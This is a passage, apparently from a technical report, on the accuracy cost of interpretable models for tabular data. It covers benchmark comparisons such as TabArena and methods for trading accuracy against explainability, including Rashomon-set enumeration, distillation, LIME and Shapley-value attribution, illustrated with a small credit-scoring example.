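One dataset can't show how common the FICO result is. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven standard machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They searched widely for good settings for every model, in 68,500 training runs, which reduces the risk that one side did better only because it was better tuned. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data. This refutes the view that only black boxes can be highly accurate, but it is a weaker claim than saying that readable models lose no accuracy on average.

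The loss of accuracy also depends on which readable model the developer tries. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. Their results show how much readable methods differ from one another, but they can't show how much accuracy these methods give up, because the study included no black boxes.

On the 137 datasets with a numerical outcome, the differences between methods were large and consistent. The EBM, the additive model built from small trees, ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, came next, along with an additive model built from neural networks and a regression with polynomial terms. Ordinary linear models were near the bottom. On the 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, the EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes, an old method, did badly, but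 the other methods' results overlapped too much for Billa and colleagues to rank them. They also tried to predict which method would do best from a dataset's properties, such as its size and how linear it was. This worked fairly well for numerical outcomes and hardly at all for yes-or-no ones.

A developer who tries only linear regression may therefore conclude that readable models lose a lot of accuracy, when an EBM would have recovered much of it. For yes-or-no outcomes, developers have little choice but to try several methods. Choosing a simpler model within one family can also sacrifice little accuracy. Optimal sparse trees were much smaller than ordinary greedy trees and only slightly less accurate, though they took about a hundred times as long to train.

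Billa and colleagues repeated the tests with training data that deliberately differed from the test data, for example by leaving out a quarter of the range of outcomes. The EBM, symbolic regression and the neural additive model remained the best methods for numerical outcomes. This matters because a model is rarely used on exactly the population it was trained on.

### The contrary evidence from TabArena

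The strongest evidence that readable models do give up some accuracy comes from *TabArena*, a public benchmark for predictions from tables. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) selected its 51 datasets from 1,053 used in earlier studies, removing duplicates, artificial data, tables made from images and very small datasets, among others. They kept the FICO data and several other datasets on credit and bankruptcy, so the benchmark covers the kind of problem that Rudin and colleagues have in mind, along with many others.

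Erickson and colleagues tried the default and 200 random settings for most models. They then combined versions of the same model with different settings into a weighted ensemble, which usually predicts better than any single version.

TabArena ranks models by Elo ratings, which chess players also use. Each dataset is a match between every pair of models, and the model with the lower error wins. The ratings turn these results into a single number for each model, so that model A should beat model B with probability

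1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Only differences between ratings matter, so the maintainers fix the scale by giving a random forest with default settings a rating of 1000.

The ratings below are from the first version, in June 2025, and from an October 2026 snapshot that Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *TabAbax*. All the models were tuned and ensembled except Kumo-Tabular, which ran with its default settings. Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a large pretrained network that reads the rows of a new table as context and predicts without further training. RealMLP is a neural network that developers train from scratch on each table, and LightGBM is a boosted-tree method similar to XGBoost.

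| Model | Elo, June 2025 | Error gap, June 2025 | Elo, October 2026 | Error gap, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 919 | 30.6% | 988 | 33.8% |
| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% | 1254 | 20.6% |
| XGBoost | 1446 | 9.1% | 1359 | 17.8% |
| LightGBM | 1532 | 8.3% | 1410 | 17.1% |
| RealMLP | 1569 | 6.4% | 1476 | 15.1% |
| Kumo-Tabular | – | – | 1957 | 4.4% |

In June 2025, the leader was 277 points ahead of the EBM, which meant it should beat the EBM on about 83% of datasets. In October 2026, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on about 98%. So the EBM is seldom the best choice if the only aim is the lowest error.

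Comparing ratings within one snapshot is safer than comparing them across the two dates. An Elo rating summarises a model's results against all the others in the pool, and the pool grew from 44 entries to 99. New opponents can shift the ratings of unchanged models, because a single number per model never fits all the results exactly. The maintainers also update the benchmark as they go. The table therefore doesn't establish that the EBM got worse between the two dates, or that it caught up with LightGBM when the distance between them shrank from 240 points to 156.

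#### How large the gaps are

Elo ignores the size of a victory. A model that wins by a hair on every dataset gets the same rating as one that wins by a mile. The columns headed "error gap" add this information. They give what Erickson and colleagues call improvability:

(model's error − lowest error of any model) / model's error

averaged over the datasets. The error is 1 minus the ROC-AUC for yes-or-no outcomes, and other standard measures for the rest. An error gap of 20.6% means that the best model for each dataset had, on average, an error 20.6% lower than the EBM's.

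This measure also depends on which models are compared. LightGBM's gap doubled between the two snapshots. This seems to be mostly because the later one included stronger models, which lowered the best error.

In the October snapshot, a rough calculation from the averages puts LightGBM's error about 4% below the EBM's and Kumo-Tabular's about 17% below. If the EBM's ROC-AUC on a dataset were 0.850, its error would be 0.150, so a 4% reduction would raise the ROC-AUC to 0.856 and a 17% reduction would raise it to about 0.875. Boosted trees therefore seem to have a reliable but small advantage over the EBM, while the best foundation models have one that is too large to dismiss easily. This larger advantage is also new, as Rudin and colleagues made their case in 2024 by comparing readable models with the black boxes of the time.

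Much of the boosted trees' lead also comes from tuning and combining models. With default settings, the June ratings were 1202 for the EBM, 1206 for LightGBM and 1229 for XGBoost, although the EBM's average error gap was still somewhat larger. A developer with no time for tuning therefore gives up very little accuracy by choosing the EBM. However, the EBM's rating of 1292 is for a weighted combination of EBMs, which is harder to read than a single EBM. With tuning alone, the EBM's rating was 1236.

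### How both findings can hold

In a September 2026 study of heart disease in 442,067 people, the readable EBM was almost as accurate as the best model, scoring 0.8430 against 0.8440. An Elo table would count this as a defeat for the EBM, the same as a loss by a wide margin, though the better model came only 0.6% closer to a perfect score. With so many people, a shortage of data can hardly have held the black boxes back. More likely, the available inputs can't explain much of the variation in heart disease, or the EBM had already captured nearly all of the pattern in them.

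Because the EBM is readable, the researchers could also edit it to repair a gap between the sexes. Someone who changes one entry in an EBM's tables knows which people's predictions will change and by how much. Rudin and colleagues mention GAM Changer, a tool that lets experts adjust an additive model's curves in this way. XGBoost has no comparable entry to change. Being able to correct a known fault may well matter more to a hospital than 0.001 in the score. However, correlated inputs may still carry information about sex, as in the census example.

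#### Noise differs between problems

TabArena's results differ by type of outcome in a way that fits the argument from noise. In the October snapshot that Cheng and colleagues report, the EBM's rating was 1302 on the 38 classification datasets and 1150 on the 13 with a numerical outcome. LightGBM's ratings were 1416 and 1514. At those ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 66% of the classification datasets and about 89% of those with a numerical outcome.

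Several of the numerical datasets record physical measurements, such as the strength of concrete, the noise of an aerofoil or the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. These quantities probably follow complicated rules and depend relatively little on chance, and Rudin and colleagues would expect few simple models to be accurate in such cases. Chance matters more in the classification datasets, which include loan defaults, customers who leave their bank and responses to marketing. In car insurance, where claim sizes are numerical but depend heavily on chance, Krúpová and colleagues found that an EBM slightly outperformed XGBoost. This suggests that the amount of chance involved matters more than whether the outcome is a number or a category. The evidence is thin, though, because there are only 13 datasets and the EBM's rating on them is very uncertain.

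If noise is the reason, the foundation models' large average lead may also shrink on the problems where people most want explanations. Cheng and colleagues trained their own foundation model, TabAbax, on artificial tables and discarded those whose outcomes were too hard to predict. They acknowledge that many real datasets resemble the discarded tables and that the model may do less well on them.

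#### A model can exist without an algorithm finding it

Rudin and colleagues argue that an accurate readable model often exists somewhere in the Rashomon set. TabArena tests whether particular algorithms, with a fixed search for settings, find one. The difference can be considerable. Rudin and colleagues report that CART, the greedy tree method from 1984, rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set even after many attempts on different samples of the data. A benchmark that used CART to represent readable models would make them look worse than they are. TabArena's choice of the EBM is much fairer, but it leaves out the optimal sparse trees and the two-layer model that did so well on the FICO data. (Newer algorithms can list an entire Rashomon set for some classes of model, so that people can choose from it.)

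Benchmarks also hold the data fixed, but in practice developers can improve the data. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that included free-text repair notes and accounts from as far back as the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by reading the models, finding errors in the data and mistaken assumptions about it, and fixing them. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that such work on the inputs could change TabArena's rankings. It could favour either readable models or black boxes, since a black box trained on the repaired data would improve too.

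Accuracy in use can also fall below accuracy in testing because people make mistakes when they enter the data. COMPAS, the re-arrest model, takes more than 130 inputs. If each has a 1% chance of a typing error, the share of forms with at least one error is

1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 73%

For a model with three inputs it would be 3%. Many of these errors will not change the decision, but Rudin says that some have affected the outcome of bail hearings. Only models with few inputs have this advantage, so an EBM with 130 inputs would not.

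TabArena also covers only data that a developer can properly divide at random into training and test cases. A lender, by contrast, trains on past applicants and predicts for future ones, after interest rates and the job market may have changed. Erickson and colleagues excluded 68 datasets that met all the other criteria but needed a different kind of split, such as one by date. Models could rank differently on such data.

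#### Measuring the cost in a particular case

The average gap is a poor guide to the gap on a single problem, so it makes sense to measure it for each one. Rudin and colleagues recommend training black-box models first, to see what accuracy is possible, and then trying to match it with modern readable methods. They suggest starting with sparse additive models, which are easier to fit than trees, and adding pairs of inputs if needed. Today the black-box models should include a tabular foundation model, or the developer may set the target too low.

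Whether the remaining gap matters depends on the decisions people will make with the model. In Zhao and Cochran's lending data, even a small gap in ROC-AUC changed who got credit. But that gap was between XGBoost and the plainest readable model. The lender would need to train an EBM on the same records to learn how much of the gap remains.

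## Training for accuracy and explainability together

Comparing XGBoost with an EBM gives a lender only two options. Many other models usually fall between them in simplicity and accuracy, and a developer can look for these by including explainability in the training objective.

### The best compromises

Joint training minimises L(f) + λC(f), the prediction loss plus a penalty for complexity, and the choice of λ decides which compromise the developer gets. Suppose a lender is considering five decision trees and measures complexity by the number of leaves. The last three columns give each tree's error plus λ times its leaves, with the lowest score in bold:

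| Tree | Leaves | Error | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.005 | λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.30 | 0.302 | 0.310 | **0.340** |
| B | 4 | 0.29 | 0.294 | 0.310 | 0.370 |
| C | 7 | 0.25 | 0.257 | **0.285** | 0.390 |
| D | 8 | 0.26 | 0.268 | 0.300 | 0.420 |
| E | 17 | 0.23 | **0.247** | 0.315 | 0.570 |

The lender has no reason to choose D, because C is both smaller and more accurate. The other four trees form the Pareto frontier. Among them, a smaller tree always makes more errors.

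Raising λ moves the choice along the frontier, from E to C at 0.002 and from C to A at 0.01, but no value of λ selects B. Going from A to B adds two leaves and removes one percentage point of error, while going from B to C adds three leaves and removes four points, so any λ low enough to justify the first step also justifies the second. Yet B is the best tree for a lender whose staff can handle no more than five leaves. The developer can find it only by limiting the number of leaves instead of penalizing each one, or by searching for the whole frontier.

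*Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) describes a search of the second kind. It measures explainability by how many inputs a model uses, how many of them interact, and how many have an effect that changes direction. The search varies which inputs the model may use, which may interact, and which must push the prediction in one direction only. A single run produces models with a range of trade-offs, and some of these models matched or beat XGBoost and EBMs on both accuracy and the explainability measures.

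### Making a network easy to imitate

A neural network has no leaves to count, so the developer needs another measure of complexity. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) proposed using the size of the decision tree needed to imitate the network. During training, they fit a tree to the network's yes-or-no predictions and calculate the average number of tests a case passes through before it reaches a leaf. This average path length is the penalty C(f).

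Networks learn through small adjustments, which require calculating how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss and the penalty. This is difficult for the penalty because a slight change usually leaves the tree the same and occasionally alters it abruptly. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to estimate the path length from the first network's parameters. The estimate changes smoothly, so it can guide the adjustments. On a speech dataset, they updated the second network only once every 25 passes through the data, and the method added about 4% to the training time.

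They tested this on medical records and speech recordings. For intensive-care patients with sepsis, their networks scored 0.05 to 0.1 higher in ROC-AUC than networks trained with ordinary penalties on the size of the weights, when the trees for both were equally short, at 2 to 10 tests. Their networks usually also beat decision trees trained directly on the data.

However, these comparisons use the network's accuracy but the tree's readability. A doctor who works through the tree by hand gets the tree's prediction, which matched the network's in only 81% to 93% of test cases, depending on the task. The penalty doesn't measure this agreement, so a short tree may mean that the network is simple or that the tree approximates it poorly.

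This matters when people draw conclusions from the tree. An intensive-care clinician found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible, since it tested measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital was stranger, predicting high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for some with it. This led the researchers to suspect that the records lacked important variables. But agreement was lowest on this task, so the tree may have misrepresented the network.

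One tree may be too crude for a whole population. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) extends the method by training a network so that a different small tree can imitate it in each of several contexts that people define in advance.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

A developer can also penalise a network for relying on particular inputs. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ask someone who knows the subject to mark inputs that should not matter, setting Aᵢⱼ to 1 if input j is irrelevant in case i and to 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

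L(f) + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ ( Aᵢⱼ × ∂/∂xᵢⱼ Σₖ log pₖ(xᵢ) )²

together with an ordinary penalty on large weights. Here pₖ(xᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to class k. The derivative, known as an input gradient, measures how much the output would change if input j changed slightly. The penalty is zero if the network ignores small changes in every marked input.

Ross and colleagues tested this method by adding a grey square to a corner of each image in a standard set of handwritten digits. The shade of the square encoded the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images, because it had learned to rely on the square's shade. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy on the test images rose to about 96%, which matched the same network's accuracy on the original digits.

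In this case, correcting the explanation also improved accuracy. The usual trade-off did not arise because the misleading input was useful only in the training data. If the test images had contained the same coded squares, the penalty would have seemed only to reduce accuracy, so a developer can't choose λ by checking accuracy on held-out data that share the flaw. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction loss. In their tests, a λ that was off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much larger λ the network did no better than guessing.

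The method can only discourage a model from using an input, which is the wrong correction when the input is relevant but the model has its effect backwards. Ross and colleagues mention a hospital model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in patients with pneumonia. Patients with asthma had received better care, so their recorded outcomes were good. Marking asthma as irrelevant would hide a real danger. Restricting the model so that asthma cannot lower the predicted risk would suit this case better.

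Someone also has to know which inputs are misleading. When nobody knows, Ross and colleagues train one network, mark the inputs it relied on most, train a second network to avoid relying on them, and repeat the process. An expert can then compare networks that are accurate for different reasons. On the altered digits, the second network had already stopped relying on the squares, even though nobody had identified them as misleading.

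A network cannot reduce its input gradients without changing how it responds to the input, because the gradients are a property of the prediction function itself. This gives penalising them an advantage over penalising a separately produced explanation, such as a language model's written reasoning, where training may change the explanation but not the behaviour. However, an input gradient only describes the effect of small changes near the training cases, and it can be close to zero even for a very important input if the network is already very confident.

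### Listing every good tree

All these methods require the developer to decide in advance what to penalise. But people often find out what they want only when they see a model they dislike, and the developer must then retrain for each new demand. Rudin and colleagues call this the interaction bottleneck. They propose computing the whole Rashomon set, which is all models within a chosen margin of the best, and letting people choose from it.

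*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first method that does this for decision trees. It scores trees as in the table above and keeps every tree whose score is at most (1 + ε) times the best score. In the example with five trees, if λ = 0.005 and ε = 10%, the best score is 0.285 and the threshold is 0.3135, so the set contains A, B, C and D. The lender who needs tree B can now choose it, even though picking the tree with the best score would not select B at any value of λ.

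TreeFARMS works in three steps.

1. It finds the best possible score and calculates the threshold.
2. It repeats the branch-and-bound search that finds a single optimal tree, but discards a partial tree only if no extension of it could meet the threshold. The partial tree in the earlier example, which could not lead to a score below 0.15 when the best was 0.14, would survive with ε = 10%, because the threshold would be 0.154.
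3. It stores the surviving trees in pieces. If 1,000 good subtrees fit on the left of a split and 1,000 on the right, and every combination meets the threshold, 2,000 stored subtrees represent a million trees.

Training many trees on random samples of the data is a poor substitute for finding the full set of near-optimal trees. On one small dataset, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees in 46 seconds, while the alternatives that Xin and colleagues tried found at most about 20,000 different trees, most of them outside the set. But the full set can be too large to store. For the re-arrest data behind the debate about COMPAS, a small λ and a margin of 15% gave 10¹² trees. In such cases, the software has to draw a sample from the set.

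When there are too many trees for a person to read, a computer can check each one against a new requirement. In *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) took the 10 million most accurate trees for a dataset and measured each tree's fairness by comparing the share of actual positives it identified in two groups. They could then draw the Pareto frontier between accuracy and fairness without retraining. Their method lists trees from best to worst, so a developer can stop early and still have the best ones, and it is up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS. For smaller sets, Rudin and colleagues describe a visual tool, TimberTrek, that people have used to browse 1,365 trees for the re-arrest data.

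The number of trees overstates how many different models there are to choose from, because many of the trees are the same rule with its tests in a different order. McTavish and colleagues therefore also count the distinct logical formulas in a set. If a developer uses data on a few hundred people to pick the fairest-looking of 10 million trees, that tree's fairness score is probably partly due to luck, so the developer should check it on data that wasn't used to choose it.

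Until recently these methods accepted only yes-or-no inputs, so a developer had to replace a figure such as income with a few questions like "is it above 40,000?". In *ArborEnum*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) show that, with a coarse set of questions, these methods can miss many good trees and even some important inputs. Their own method handles every possible cut-point. On a credit dataset with 174,581 cut-points, an approximate version took about a minute, while none of four earlier methods finished within 100 hours and 128 GB of memory. Across 20 datasets, the approximate version found on average at least 94.5% of the trees found by the most thorough method that finished. Speed is therefore much less of an obstacle than in 2022, at least for trees with up to about five levels of questions.

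### Distilling a black box into a readable model

Listing trees doesn't help if every good model is more complicated than a small tree. In that case a developer can use distillation, in which a black box helps train a readable model. The simplest form trains the readable model on the black box's predictions, including their quirks. Jia and colleagues' method, TabDistill, passes on only a list of the inputs that seem to interact.

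The EBM software normally makes this list with FAST, its method for finding pairs. TabDistill looks for interactions inside a tabular foundation model instead:

1. Give the data to a foundation model. Jia and colleagues mainly used TabPFN.
2. For each row, hide different combinations of inputs and record how the prediction changes.
3. From these changes, identify the groups of two or three inputs with the strongest joint effect in that row.
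4. Count how often each group appears across the rows, and keep the most frequent ones.
5. Train an EBM on the real outcomes, with a table for each group on the list.

The credit example from earlier, in which a short history and heavy credit use add 4 to the log-odds only when both are present, shows how hiding inputs reveals a joint effect. With both visible, the contribution is 4. Hiding either or both reduces it to 0. The joint effect is

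4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4

A past delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, independently of each other, so the same calculation gives 5.5 − 3 − 2.5 + 0 = 0. With 30 inputs, there are over a billion combinations to hide, so TabDistill uses a tool called SPEX, which assumes that only a few groups matter and identifies them from a limited number of tests. It then scores the groups with an index related to Shapley values, a common way of dividing a prediction among inputs.

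#### What the interactions add

Jia and colleagues tested the method on 35 datasets with numerical outcomes and 44 classification datasets, all with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than 10 inputs. They gave EBMs between one and eight interactions and ranked nine ways of choosing them, seven of which were variants of TabDistill. When the EBM could have only one interaction, TabDistill's average rank for numerical outcomes was 1.82 and FAST's was 3.56 (1 is best). With eight interactions, the ranks were 4.23 and 4.91. Choosing interactions well evidently matters most when the EBM can have only a few, which is also when it is easiest to read. On the classification datasets, however, FAST had slightly better ROC-AUC results with five or six interactions.

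They also compared an EBM that had four of TabDistill's interactions with other models, on the numerical datasets from a public collection called PMLB. These are the average ranks by mean absolute error:

| Model | Average rank |
|---|---|
| TabPFN | 1.63 |
| EBM with TabDistill's interactions | 2.26 |
| XGBoost | 3.30 |
| Linear regression | 4.33 |
| Additive model with smooth curves, same interactions | 4.65 |
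| Decision tree | 4.78 |

The EBM beat XGBoost and came fairly close to its teacher. However, the comparison did not include an EBM with FAST's interactions, so it doesn't show how much of the lead over XGBoost came from distillation. The datasets were also small, and ranks don't show the size of the differences. In a case study of 1,538 advertisements for used Fiat 500 cars, the average price error was 536 with TabDistill's interactions and 540 with FAST's, an improvement of less than 1%.

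In the same case study, an interaction between latitude, longitude and type of car showed that non-sport models were most expensive in the north-east of the area, where sport models were cheapest. FAST considers only pairs of inputs, so it could not propose a single table for all three. But a table with three inputs is harder to read than one with two, so part of TabDistill's gain may come from making the EBM less readable.

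#### Why an imperfect tool is good enough here

SPEX explains TabPFN post hoc, and its explanation may be wrong. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that TabDistill can also pass on the foundation model's mistakes. When they selected eight interactions using 100 samples instead of 500, only 60% of them stayed the same.

Such errors do less harm here than they would in a notice to a rejected applicant. The EBM learns its tables from real outcomes, so if SPEX proposes a useless pair, that pair's table will probably hold values near zero and take a place that a better pair could have had. The lender may lose some accuracy, which it can measure. The applicant's explanation still comes from the numbers the EBM added up, so it is exact even if SPEX's account of TabPFN is completely wrong.

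### What the penalties measure

Developers use the number of leaves, path lengths and interactions in a model as proxies for how well people understand it, because these are easy to count. These measures can improve a lot without people understanding the model any better.

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) trains a neural network on tabular data, then uses a penalty to break its internal signals into features, only some of which are active for any one case. The prediction is a weighted sum of these features, and each is described by a short rule, such as "age at most 20.5 and at most 24.5 working hours a week". The rules have about two conditions on average, and the model came close to XGBoost's performance on most of seven datasets. A single prediction used about 3 features for spam detection but 115 for forest type, where a reader would have to go through roughly 250 conditions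 to follow it. Many rules also covered only some of the cases that strongly activated their feature, in one instance 24%.

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach in *Improving Explanations* by asking participants to rate how well they understood each input in two datasets, one about customers leaving a phone company and one about smoking. For each model, they picked the ten most predictive inputs, kept the five that people understood best, and compared the result with a model that used the five most predictive. Choosing the better-understood inputs lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points in three of four comparisons and raised it by 0.2 in the other. These losses are small, but the study covered only two datasets.

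The ratings were less reassuring, because only 54 people gave usable answers, about 14 for each input, and the researchers did not restrict the sample to people who would receive such explanations. In the smoking data, "hearing (left)" got the worst rating, worse than specialised blood tests, perhaps because participants didn't know what scale it used. Understanding the inputs also does not guarantee a clear explanation. One of the resulting texts listed two facts as counting against the prediction that the customer would stay: their contract "is not Month-to-month" and their payment method "is not Electronic check". Rossberg and colleagues judged the new explanations more understandable "at face value" but have not yet tested them on users.

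## Explaining a trained model from outside: surrogates and feature attribution

A lender that already relies on an XGBoost model may not want to replace or retrain it. The lender can explain the model post hoc, usually by entering chosen inputs and watching how the score changes. But different tools can give different explanations of the same score, often because they measure different things.

A small example shows how. An applicant's file has three yes-or-no items: a late payment (a), heavy use of existing credit (b) and a reminder letter about a missed payment (c). Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The lender's model computes a risk score:

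s = 0.2 + 0.3a + 0.4ab

The model's score starts at 0.2. A late payment adds 0.3, and heavy credit use adds another 0.4, but only for someone who also has a late payment. The letter has no effect on the score. An applicant with all three items therefore scores 0.9. Readers can understand this formula without an explanation tool, so it is useful for checking what the tools return.

### Global surrogates

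A global surrogate imitates the black box for all cases. The developer builds it in four steps.

1. Collect a set of cases, such as past applicants.
2. Run the black box on each case and record its prediction f(xᵢ).
3. Train a readable model g on those predictions, instead of on the true outcomes, by minimising (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))².
4. Measure on fresh cases how closely g agrees with f.

Suppose half of all applicants have a late payment and half use their credit heavily, independently of each other. The bank sends a letter to everyone who pays late and to nobody else, so c always equals a. The best surrogate that is a weighted sum of a and b is then 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.2b. It gives 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 to applicants with neither trait, only a late payment, only heavy credit use, and both. The model gives them 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. If the lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.4, the surrogate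 and the model agree on every decision. But heavy credit use adds 0.2 to everyone's risk in the surrogate, while in the model it adds 0.4 for people with a late payment and nothing for the rest.

A small decision tree can imitate the model perfectly by testing for a late payment and then for heavy use. A tree that tests for the letter and then for heavy use imitates it just as perfectly, although the model never uses the letter. More applicants of the same kind would not distinguish the two trees, because the letter and the late payment always occur together.

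A global surrogate needs only one prediction per case and a short training run, after which each explanation takes almost no computation. The main failure of global surrogates, which Rudin saw in ProPublica's surrogate for COMPAS, is that agreement with the model on real cases cannot show which of several correlated inputs the model uses. The lender could settle the question by testing the model on an invented applicant with a late payment and no letter. The model would still give 0.9, so the letter does not affect the score.

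### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) relies on invented cases of this sort. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it as a surrogate for a model's behaviour near a single case. A curve looks almost straight up close, so a weighted sum may describe a complicated model well near one applicant even if no weighted sum describes it everywhere.

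1. Divide the case into parts that a person can recognise. In a table these are the inputs, in a text the words, and in a photograph patches of similar pixels.
2. Create variants by switching off random parts, and ask the model for its prediction for each variant. Switching off can mean deleting a word, greying out a patch, or replacing an entry in a table with a reference value or a random draw from the data.
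3. Weight each variant z by its nearness to the original case x, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). D is a distance, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a weighted sum g that uses at most K parts, by minimising Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))². Its coefficients are the explanation.

Three inputs give only eight variants, so LIME can use each variant once. Suppose that switching an input off sets it to 0, and let D² be the number of inputs switched off. The coefficient is then 0.3 + 0.4p for the late payment and 0.4p for heavy use, where p is the weighted share of variants that keep any given input. If σ = 1, then p = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73.

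| Kernel width σ | Late payment | Heavy use | Letter | Surrogate's score for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |

LIME correctly gives the letter a coefficient of zero, because some variants have a late payment without a letter. But the coefficient for heavy use nearly doubles from the widest kernel to the narrowest. A narrow kernel puts nearly all the weight on the applicant and on variants with one item missing, so the coefficients approach the effect of removing each item alone (0.7 and 0.4). A wide kernel counts all eight variants about equally. Both are valid for neighbourhoods of different sizes, but a user who sees only the coefficients won't know which size the software used. With K = 1, the explanation would omit heavy use.

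When a model has many inputs, LIME can try only a random sample of the variants, so a second run on the same case can produce a different explanation. *Green LIME* (2025), which uses the statistical design of experiments to improve the method, calls this instability the most frequent criticism of LIME. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable, but another seed might rank a different input first.

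The invented cases can also be unrealistic because the usual sampling ignores how inputs depend on one another, as *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out. Choosing the kernel width is especially hard when there are many inputs. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) sort the many published variants of LIME by the problems they address, which also include poorly fitting surrogates and long running times. They warn that fixing one problem can make another worse.

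Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged from the start that no weighted sum will fit if the model is strongly nonlinear even near the case, although the user can measure the fit on the variants. They also acknowledged that the choice of parts matters. For example, a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole image, which no set of patches can express.

The best example in the LIME paper is a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training texts, 99% of them about atheism. A developer can see from this that something is wrong even if the coefficients are inexact, but a lender that must rank the principal reasons for its decision on an applicant needs much more precise coefficients.

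In 2016, a laptop could use 5,000 variants of the input to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest in under 3 seconds. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about 10 minutes.

### Shapley values

LIME's coefficients need not add up to anything in particular. With σ = 1 they sum to 0.88, although the applicant scores only 0.7 more than someone with a clean file. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members, always accounts for exactly the whole difference. For input i it is

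φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the model's score when only the inputs in S are present. The first bracket makes this the same as adding the inputs in every possible order and averaging what each one adds when it arrives.

Let "absent" mean 0 for now. The score starts at 0.2, and the letter never changes it, so only the order of the other two matters. If the late payment comes first, it adds 0.3 and heavy use then adds 0.4. If heavy use comes first, it adds nothing and the late payment then adds 0.7. The averages are

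late payment: (0.3 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.5

heavy use: (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2

and the letter gets 0. Together they make up the 0.7 between 0.2 and 0.9. As in Shanklin and colleagues' credit example, they don't show what a correction would achieve. Removing the late payment alone would lower the score by 0.7, and removing the heavy use alone would lower it by 0.4.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a set of methods for estimating Shapley values of predictions. Others had already used Shapley values for this purpose, but Lundberg and Lee gave a reason to prefer them. They showed that, among explanations that assign each input a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values satisfy three properties: the numbers sum to the prediction, an absent input gets zero, and an input's number doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input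 adds at least as much to every combination of other inputs. The proof takes as given v, the function that assigns a value to each subset of inputs, so it doesn't define what it means for an input to be absent.

#### The reference point

Most models need a value for every input, so a tool that leaves one out has to substitute another value. That choice determines what the explanation compares the applicant with. Here are the Shapley values for four possible reference applicants. The letter's value is 0 in every case.

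| Reference applicant | Reference score | Late payment | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither item | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Late payment only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Heavy use only | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Both items | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the four | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

When the reference applicant also has a late payment, the tool correctly attributes none of the difference in scores to it, because a late payment they share can't explain why one scored higher. So if a lender compares a rejected applicant with people who narrowly passed, as the CFPB allows, and those people typically have a late payment too, the tool will list heavy credit use but not the late payment.

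Often no single reference is the obvious choice, so tools average over many references from the data. The four kinds of applicant are equally common here, so the last row gives the result: 0.30 for the late payment, 0.15 for heavy use and 0 for the letter. These values account for the difference between the applicant's score of 0.9 and the average score of 0.45.

#### Breaking or keeping the correlations

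To get those averages, the tool combines some of the applicant's values with other people's values, even if the combination cannot occur. If it keeps the fact that the applicant received a letter but takes the late-payment value from a random file, half the resulting combinations have a letter and no late payment. Researchers call this the interventional or marginal version because it sets inputs without regard to how they normally go together.

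The conditional version averages only over people who share the known values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | the inputs in S have the applicant's values ]

Everyone with a letter has a late payment, so knowing about the letter is now as good as knowing about the late payment. The two versions differ in two of the eight rows below.

| Known inputs | v, correlations broken | v, correlations kept |
|---|---|---|
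| None | 0.45 | 0.45 |
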